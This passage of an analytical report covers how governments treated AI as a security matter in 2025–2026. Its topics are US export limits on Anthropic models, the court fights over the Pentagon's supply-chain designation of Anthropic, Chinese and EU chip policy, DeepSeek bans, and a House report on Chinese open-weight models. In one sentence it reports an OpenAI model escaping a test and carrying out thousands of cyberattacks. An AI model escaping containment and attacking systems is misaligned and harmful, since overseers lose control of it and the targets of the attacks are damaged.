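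Supporters of the framing account can point to earlier claims of danger, many of them from Anthropic itself. It had called Mythos too dangerous to release widely. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should be able to block models that pose catastrophic risks. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". On this view, Anthropic made the securitizing move, and officials accepted it more fully than the company wanted. But the timing fits this view poorly, because Anthropic's warnings in April led to no restriction for two months, whereas the order came within days of Amazon's report.

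Officials may also have been persuaded in private. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* cites reports that Bessent and other officials heard about the research from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had called the White House, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks.

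If Jassy did warn a cabinet secretary about a danger to the country, that looks like a securitizing move before an audience with the power to act. But officials talk to somebody before almost every decision, so a theory that counts any private conversation as the decisive speech can explain every designation and can never be proved wrong. It would help to know what Jassy said, and whether officials who heard it from him reacted differently from those who only read the technical report.

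Wæver's early version of the theory avoids this difficulty because it does not require an audience. It describes the order accurately but does not explain why Lutnick wrote it.

Most of the recorded reaction outside the government was hostile to the restrictions. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift them, House members asked questions, and a customer sued. None of them had the power to lift the order, and Lutnick credited the work with Anthropic for its removal. The designation's collapse after these objections would fit the framing account if the objectors were the audience whose consent it needed. But a researcher who had named that enabling audience on June 12 would probably have picked a few senior officials, whose views are not on record.

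Secrecy also makes it hard to test whether a model's abilities alone explain how the government treats it. The government's test of cyber abilities is classified. By early August officials had finished the voluntary framework and begun discussing it with companies, but they did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether two equally capable models receive the same treatment. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that officials increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

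### "I am the Hoax Buster"

Trump's public statements about AI are a poor guide to what his administration did. *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that on July 29, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and carried out thousands of cyberattacks, he said "We're looking at controls" but added that he did not want to fall behind China. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and posted a warning that AI's builders believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. OPB carried a report that the post had drawn more than 70 million views.

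On September 14 Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World", in a post quoted by RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He also called efforts to limit the technology a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

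Lutnick's June order was about foreign armed forces using a model against the United States, while Trump's September post denied that AI itself threatened humanity. A person can consistently believe in the first danger and not the second. The contrast fits Sears's finding that governments respond much less to threats to humanity than to threats from rivals.

Trump's attack on limits in general is harder to reconcile with the actions of his government, which had just forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to delay a third. He did not abolish the testing framework after the post. A researcher who measured securitization by counting threatening words in the president's statements would conclude that AI had become less of a security matter in September. The sharpest legal change had come in June, and the government had said almost nothing in public beforehand.

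On September 29, two weeks after the "hoax" post, Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. Researchers normally use that term for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, often in warnings, but Trump meant it as praise. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition.

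Governments rarely rename a technology without changing the law, and the new name made no model or chip easier or harder to export. This is only weak evidence against the framing account, which concerns claims of danger, not names in general. The new name also caught on slowly. Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), and Trump himself conceded that the technology "might be too super" at times. BIS used the new term when it announced its November rule on data centres, but the rule still sets its limit in TPP.

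## Who has to accept that a supplier is a threat?

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models ended a week after a customer sued over them, so judges had little chance to examine them. Two courts have considered the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made three months earlier. They reached different results from much the same events, and the government had to produce its internal records. The case therefore provides unusually good evidence of who has to accept that a supplier is a threat.

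### From a contract clause to a designation

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. The company's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects a target and attacks it without a human decision. The Pentagon lived with these limits for about two years. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, so the court papers do too.)

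That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

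On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, treating the company as essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered his department to designate it. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

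Three days later, on Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo setting out the risk, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

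### Two laws with different definitions

Hegseth relied on two laws. The first, section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The second, section 4713, is part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security that the legal blog Notice & Comment calls "rarely used". Their definitions of supply-chain risk differ by only a few words.

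| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do to a product or system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" its use |
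| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Who must hear the reasons | Committees of Congress | The supplier, beforehand unless the need is urgent |
| Court that reviewed it | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |

Neither law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded in California that it had no statutory basis.

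### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in California on March 9. Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company on nearly every claim on August 27. She reviewed the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's post, and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's post. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

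Lin first examined the technical case. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model after the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see what users ask. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and cloud companies test before use. The government did not rebut this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. In a declaration on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his declaration a week later discussed only the risk from future updates.

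The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin held that this was not enough, because section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had stated its objections openly. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its records contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. Its own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

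Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and she called the government's case an "empty invocation of national security". She cited the insults in the two posts, the memo's complaints about the press, and officials' conduct, which did not fit a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential, Michael had kept negotiating, and since April officials had been discussing joint work on Anthropic's Mythos model. Lin cancelled the designation but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

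### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers.

The majority's argument depends on the word "manipulate". The judges took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for any reason, and took "deny" to mean declining to allow, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group critical of the ruling. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles and refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. On the majority's reading, the company therefore manipulates Claude in a way that can deny its use to the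 Pentagon. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought them irrelevant.

The majority also found some evidence of the danger in past events. Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users more than once, and the dispute over the operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch". The majority answered that the Pentagon would need newer versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train, and could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

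Lin had considered the same two kinds of incident and gave them little weight. In her account, the best-known refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude being used in the operation. The two limits in dispute existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The majority's view makes most sense as a prediction that a company unwilling to permit a use in a contract might later train its model to refuse it.

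Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, Congress did not mean to include a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She added that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk a designation.

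The two courts applied different definitions of supply-chain risk, so their rulings on it do not conflict. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it acted because of Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority found that it acted because the company refused a contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands until the court agrees to do so. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed panels that sided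 with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Risk, contract dispute or political offence?

The argument that Anthropic was a real risk starts from the fact that nobody can fully inspect what a trained model will do. Judge Neomi Rao, the other member of the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic says openly that it trains values into Claude. If a future version refused a lawful order during a battle, the soldiers relying on it would be in just as much danger even if the company had meant well. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military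 uses of its technology".

This is a good reason for the Pentagon to be careful about relying on Claude, but a less convincing explanation of what Hegseth did. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than those models. Michael's email also weakens that explanation, because signing a new contract would not have changed how Claude was trained. The Pentagon could reply that signing would have shown the company was willing to cooperate, which is some evidence of what it would do with the next version.

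The contract reading fits the timing of the threat. While the two sides were exchanging drafts of one clause, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not sign. This reading also explains why he could threaten, in the same meeting, both to exclude the company as a danger and to conscript it as essential. The two threats are hard to reconcile as descriptions of Anthropic, but both put pressure on it to accept.

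If this was a contract dispute, the ordinary remedy was to buy from someone else, as Hegseth said he could. The Pentagon answered that switching suppliers would not keep Claude out of products it bought from other contractors. Lin thought the normal rules for barring companies from government work could deal with subcontractors. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every contractor's use of Claude, which is probably the best practical argument for the measure he chose.

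Unlike a contract dispute, the political reading explains why a housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude and why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor's business. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology at length, and Michael listed its behaviour in the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the records until the dispute had become public.

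On the other side, Amodei had campaigned for AI regulation for years while the Pentagon kept giving his company work. The majority relied on this to distinguish his general views from his refusal of the term. The timing cannot separate the refusal from his criticism of the term, because he made both in the same public statement. A better test would be a company that refused the term quietly, or one that accepted it and kept criticizing it.

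On the present evidence, the contract dispute best explains why Hegseth threatened Anthropic, and political anger best explains how severe the punishment was. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the risk fit the statute and whether the Pentagon had enough support for finding that risk, so it did not have to find that fear of a faulty model had driven the decision.

The case also counts against two of the general explanations of designations. Claude's abilities explain why the Pentagon wanted it so badly, but not why similarly capable rivals were not designated. Administrative routine explains even less, because the secretary announced the decision on a Friday and his officials gave the reasons on the next working day.

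### Which audiences mattered

Federal agencies accepted the claim first. Within hours of Trump's post, the government's main purchasing agency announced it was suspending Anthropic's models. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with the company "per POTUS". They could follow the president's order without believing that Claude was dangerous.

Companies also reacted before any judge had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Justice Department later told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, as the law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. For almost a month, though, a post without legal authority had led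 companies to change their behavior because they did not want to lose military business.

Section 3252 requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Lin's ruling mentions no request from Congress for the missing explanation.

The courts are the best candidate for the enabling audience in the framing account because they had the power to stop the designations. Congress had named the D.C. Circuit in the 2018 law, so researchers do not have to pick this audience after seeing the outcome. The results fit the account, since Lin rejected the section 3252 designation and it fell, while the D.C. Circuit accepted the other and it stands.

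But a court's acceptance is weaker than the theory suggests. Judges decide whether the official followed the law and had enough support for the decision, not whether they themselves see a threat, and they give officials extra room on national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the supply of military AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judges who doubted that Anthropic was dangerous could still have voted for that order. Judge Henderson, who was on the panel, called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach by the department" in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

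The wording of the law also determines how much evidence judges can test. Under section 3252, the government must show that an adversary might subvert a system, and facts such as a friendly email can count against that. If "any person" can be a risk under section 4713 without a bad motive, as the majority held, such facts hardly matter. A supplier that controls how its product behaves already meets much of the definition. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. Unless the full court changes the ruling, future defence secretaries have a good reason to choose section 4713, which puts their case before more lenient judges.

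### Chinese companies in American courts

Courts have also tested the Pentagon's listings of Chinese companies. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of its list of Chinese military companies, which would have stopped Americans from investing in Xiaomi. The evidence included a state award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's spending on 5G and AI. Xiaomi sued, and in March a judge blocked the listing because the evidence was too weak. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove the company. A new president had taken office since the listing, which may have made it easier for the Pentagon to agree to the removal.

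Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, has had a harder time. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That August, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter relayed a report that the Pentagon would drop the listing because its lawyers thought they would lose. The Pentagon withdrew the listing in October but immediately issued a new one based on new information. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held on August 18 that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond first. The court sent the matter back without cancelling the listing.

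Five weeks later, different judges on the same court treated a similar error alleged by Anthropic as harmless. Anthropic had at least received the Pentagon's evidence on March 19 and could answer it before Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3. The 2018 law also allows late notice in urgent cases. The majority took the failed appeal to Hegseth as proof that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, which the judges in *Hesai* had refused to assume. But Hegseth had already written "This decision is final" in his February post, so the appeal was probably a poor test of whether an earlier hearing would have mattered.

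| Case | What the court decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 2021 | The evidence was too weak | Removed from the list |
| WuXi AppTec, August 2026 | All three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient | Listing blocked for now |
| DJI, August 2026 | Three of the company's four arguments failed | Still listed |
| Hesai, August 2026 | The company had no chance to respond beforehand | Still listed |
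| Anthropic, section 3252 | The designation was baseless and retaliatory | Cancelled |
| Anthropic, section 4713 | The Pentagon had ample support | In force |

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the ruling for WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug services company. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) covers the ruling for the drone maker DJI. In all three cases where judges stopped a designation, they found fault with the government's reasons, and sometimes also with its procedure. Hesai won on procedure alone and stayed on the list. Companies with weak cases are less likely to sue, so the table probably makes the courts look stricter with the government than they are.

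## Do governments facing the same technology decide alike?

In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, and within a month Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it. Both governments treated the chip as a security problem that year. US officials had worried about China having it, while Chinese officials worried about China coming to rely on it.

Europe and the many countries that had to decide about DeepSeek are a fairer test of the accounts than China and the United States, which are in such different positions.

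### Security language in Chinese AI policy

Chinese leaders presented AI as a security matter well before the October 2022 chip controls. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng 2021) argues that the central government did so to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Provincial officials have many other priorities, and companies may prefer safer investments, but both have a reason to put AI first if Beijing says that national security depends on it.

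This differs from the Copenhagen School's standard case, in which officials invoke a threat to win permission for emergency measures. In Zeng's account, Beijing wanted its audience to contribute effort more than to grant permission, so the likely result was a local subsidy rather than a ban. Zeng thinks the language worked partly because of China's historical anxieties about its technology and the Communist Party's concern for the security of its rule. Great-power rivalry intensified both. Zeng also warns that the approach could turn China inward and seriously harm the industry it was meant to help.

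After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some in China feared both losing ground to the United States and a threat to the party's ideology and the regime, according to Zeng (2025) in *ChatGPT as a security threat*. A chatbot trained largely on foreign text could give millions of people information that censors keep out of newspapers. In *A Reshaped World?*, a translated article from CSIS, scholars at China's Huaqiao University also discuss control of information, along with productivity and the power to set standards.

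China's rules for public chatbots took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and to undergo a security assessment if their services could influence public opinion. Meanwhile, the government kept supporting Chinese developers. The capability account can explain why Beijing wanted to catch up with OpenAI, but not why it also saw danger in a chatbot's answers. Beijing saw that danger because the ruling party was among the things it wanted to protect.

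However, Zeng's own *Artificial Intelligence with Chinese Characteristics* (2022) argues that economic priorities drive Chinese AI policy more than security priorities do, and that the policy is not a unified plan from the top, according to Forsyth's *Book Review*. Forsyth finds strong evidence in the book that the policy has many aims but is less convinced that the policy is disunited. Özdemir (2025), who analysed strategic documents such as China's 2017 AI plan, puts more weight on regime survival and national sovereignty.

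Zeng's two findings are compatible if officials use security language to reach economic goals. A city that wants a new industry can justify the cost by repeating Beijing's warnings. In that case, the warnings are poor evidence of what anyone fears, and a researcher who counted them would overestimate the role of security.

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has swung between control and growth since 2017, depending on how Beijing saw the country's technology and economy relative to others. This is close to the capability account, but here policy depends on what leaders believe about their country's position. Those beliefs can be modest. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, finds considerable admiration for American leadership and an emphasis on catching up, not overtaking.

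### Refusing chips that Chinese companies want

China's internet regulator announced its review of Micron on March 31, 2023, the same day Japan announced new controls on chipmaking equipment. It published the result on May 21, as G7 leaders ended a summit at which they had criticized economic coercion. The regulator said Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems but never described them. A regulator that had found a dangerous flaw would normally also tell other owners of the chips how to protect themselves.

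Micron was also easy to replace. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make similar memory chips, and so, increasingly, do China's CXMT and YMTC. The capability account explains this choice of target well if it includes leverage, because Beijing could hurt an American company without much harm to China. The choice also fits the domestic account, because Chinese memory makers stood to gain. The framing account explains the form of the decision better than its target. Calling the matter cybersecurity let the regulator act without public evidence and without admitting to trade retaliation. The regulator also had little persuading to do, since most operators of critical infrastructure in China belong to the state.

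Nvidia is a harder case because Chinese companies badly wanted its chips. On July 31, 2025, the regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track the chip or switch it off. It cited calls by American legislators for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. According to press reports, the regulator told large companies in September to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and by November officials had told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

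By late 2026 Beijing was rationing the more powerful H200. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 of them, but the government had not approved large-scale imports because it was reluctant to depend more on American technology. An eight-chip server cost more than 6 million yuan at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier.

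The terms on which China rations H200 chips are better evidence of its purpose than the talk of backdoors. In July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models but should use Chinese processors first to run them. A hidden off switch would be just as dangerous in a chip used for training. But Chinese chips can replace H200s more easily for running models than for training them, so the distinction makes sense if the aim is to limit dependence on foreign chips and find customers for Chinese chipmakers.

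A simple capability account, in which states collect all the computing power they can get, cannot explain why Beijing kept out hundreds of thousands of chips that were better than its own. Realists can reply that Beijing gave up some power now for independence later, which is plausible given that Washington had stopped and restarted H20 sales within about three months. The domestic account also fits, but it has to explain why Huawei's interests prevailed over those of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and a government worried about dependence would have sided with Huawei anyway.

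Chinese officials made their most prominent security claim about the H20, the weaker chip, and said much less in public about the H200. The ministries responsible did not answer questions about the Hong Kong stockpile. Much of the policy never appeared in public statements, as with "is informed" letters in the United States.

### Europe's weaker sense of threat

Most European governments are US allies and use many of the same chips, but they were slower than the US to treat chips as a security matter. *Semiconductor and ICT Industrial Policy in the US and EU* (Donnelly, 2023) compares US and EU policy on chips and 5G networks from 2019 onwards. It uses congruence analysis, a method that compares each theory's predictions with what governments did to see which fits best.

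Liberal theorists expect governments to buy from the cheapest supplier and rely on trade to keep relations friendly. The realist Kenneth Waltz expected states to build up their own capacity even when no one was threatening them. Stephen Walt, whose balance-of-threat theory is also realist, expected them to respond to particular threats. Donnelly finds that both American parties moved to Walt's position, while the EU combined all three because its members disagreed.

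The US CHIPS and Science Act, which became law in August 2022, provided $54 billion for semiconductors and limited what recipients could produce in China. The EU kept to a market approach until 2019 and began taking concrete measures only in 2022. Donnelly thinks political attitudes were the main reason for the difference, since the European Commission, the EU's executive, had to accommodate the more economically liberal preferences of the EU's most powerful member state.

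This partly supports the framing account, because Americans and Europeans were assessing the same Chinese companies. But their attitudes may also reflect different security and economic interests. US forces might have to fight China over Taiwan, whereas German carmakers had long earned a large share of their profits in China. Donnelly's comparison does not separate these explanations.

Farrand (2024), in *The Economy–Security Nexus*, finds plenty of security language in EU chip policy, but mostly about a different danger, dependence itself. EU officials say they want to protect "strategic autonomy", the ability to act without such dependence. The COVID-19 pandemic did much to create this concern, because factories closed just as people stuck at home were buying more computers. The concern also grew because China processes 98 percent of the world's gallium and 80 percent of its germanium,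 both of which chipmakers use.

The EU responded with a law that aims to give it the capacity to extract 10 percent of the strategic raw materials it uses each year, process 40 percent and recycle 25 percent. Farrand calls such laws "regulatory mercantilist" because they pursue wealth and security together. They may change where Europe gets its gallium, but they don't cast suspicion on any particular company.

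In 2023, the political scientist Daniel Mügge described a similar trend in EU digital regulation, with security joining older justifications such as the single market and the protection of citizens. The EU's power to act on security grounds is limited because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Its AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A Commission official as worried about a model as Howard Lutnick was in June 2026 could not have sent a letter equivalent to his.

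National governments have taken Europe's toughest measures. In 2020 the EU agreed on guidelines for dealing with high-risk suppliers of 5G equipment, but by June 2023 only ten of its 27 members had used them to restrict or exclude such suppliers. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. It suspended the order seven weeks later, after China restricted exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers warned of shortages.

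Britain, which is outside the EU, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The change imposed no restrictions on anyone, so it was not a security designation.

The US and British institutes had tested some American models together. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two close allies had dropped the word "safety" within four months of each other, but only Britain replaced it with "security". The models' abilities cannot explain that difference, although it is only a difference in names.

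### DeepSeek on government devices

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and its app was soon among the most downloaded in many countries. Dozens of governments then had to decide, mostly within a few weeks, whether officials could use it.

| Government | When | What it restricted | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's finance ministry | January 2025 | AI tools on office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek | Confidentiality of government documents |
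| US Navy | January 2025 | Any use by its members | Security and ethical concerns |
| Taiwan | January 31, 2025 | Use by government agencies | Data leaks and national information security |
| Australia | February 4, 2025 | All DeepSeek products on government systems and devices | An unacceptable security risk |
| South Korean ministries, including defence | February 2025 | Access from official computers | Leaks of sensitive information |
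| Canada | February 2025 | Use on government mobile devices | Collection and retention of personal data |
| Netherlands | February 2025 | Use by civil servants | Spying by states with hostile cyber programmes |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | Use in public administration | The Chinese state's possible access to data |

Nearly all the stated grounds concern data, and none concerns the model's capability. The app sends what users type to servers in China, where the law requires companies to support state intelligence work. A ban on these grounds would apply equally to a much weaker chatbot. This fits Kot's argument about distinguishability, because a foreign government cannot tell which Chinese companies the state will ask for help. R1's ability mattered indirectly, by making the app popular enough for civil servants to want it.

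Popularity also helps explain the choice of target. Australia's order named only DeepSeek, although the same Chinese law applies to Alibaba and Moonshot, which also offered chatbots. Officials in Canberra had to answer questions about the product in the news. This supports the framing account, or at least counts against the idea that officials compared the risks of all Chinese chatbots and picked the worst.

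Some countries treated DeepSeek as an ordinary privacy problem. Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data on January 30, after the company said that European law did not apply to it. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads suspended in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its practices. DeepSeek can satisfy a privacy regulator by changing its practices, but it cannot change Chinese intelligence law. A ban is therefore hard to lift when a government bases it on a foreign state's power over the company.

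India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps after a deadly border clash in 2020. But on January 30, 2025, its technology minister said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Because the models are open-weight, India could do this without sending data to China. The finance ministry's rule applied to ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, since typing a secret document into either one sends it abroad.

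### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

American legislators focused first on DeepSeek's app and later on companies' use of Chinese model weights. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", according to CyberScoop. Some US departments banned DeepSeek, but companies remained free to use Chinese models, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot relayed in July 2026. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the Select Committee and the Homeland Security Committee published a report on companies that use Chinese models.

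The argument about data is much weaker for these companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarize roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees themselves accept that this arrangement substantially reduces the risk that user data will go directly to China.

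The chairmen therefore base their case on other dangers. In the report's foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. The food delivery company DoorDash, which has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, told investigators that replacing one of them could take six months.

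The comparison with Huawei is imperfect. Network equipment depends on its maker for updates and repairs, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid any Chinese developer nor signed a commercial agreement with one. Beijing cannot disable a model already stored on an American server. The chairmen reply that newer licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. If it did, the models American companies already had would age but keep working. A stronger argument is that a model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests do not detect, which is a supply-chain risk wherever the model runs.

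The House Select Committee on China's press release for the report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), described dependence on Chinese models as addiction. In July 2025, Lutnick had said he wanted Chinese developers to get addicted to American technology. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), in China's state-run Global Times, had already quoted Chinese experts who blamed the inquiry on American fears of losing technological dominance.

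The chairmen's newest evidence is an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Chinese model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that analysts should ask what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are.

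This is good evidence that the model is dangerous, but it does little to support banning American companies from using it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including one to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That could reduce dependence on Chinese models and exposure to hidden flaws, but criminals could still download the weights. The chairmen's own example is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in autumn 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The banks could not have prevented these breaches by choosing a different AI supplier.

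In June the US government made Anthropic keep two closed models from all foreigners, yet Americans could still freely download an open-weight model from Zhipu, because Zhipu's Entity List entry restricts only exports to the company. Ding and Dafoe's formula explains the difference fairly well, because a government gains little by restricting something everyone already has.

The domestic account has some support too. The chairmen's first recommendation is to build an American alternative, which would benefit American developers. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) found no general US ban on Chinese open-weight models as of late July, and the November report did not create one. Both chairmen will lose their posts in January, when Democrats take control of the House. For now, the report is a securitizing move that its audience has neither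 accepted nor rejected.

### Comparing the words of three governments

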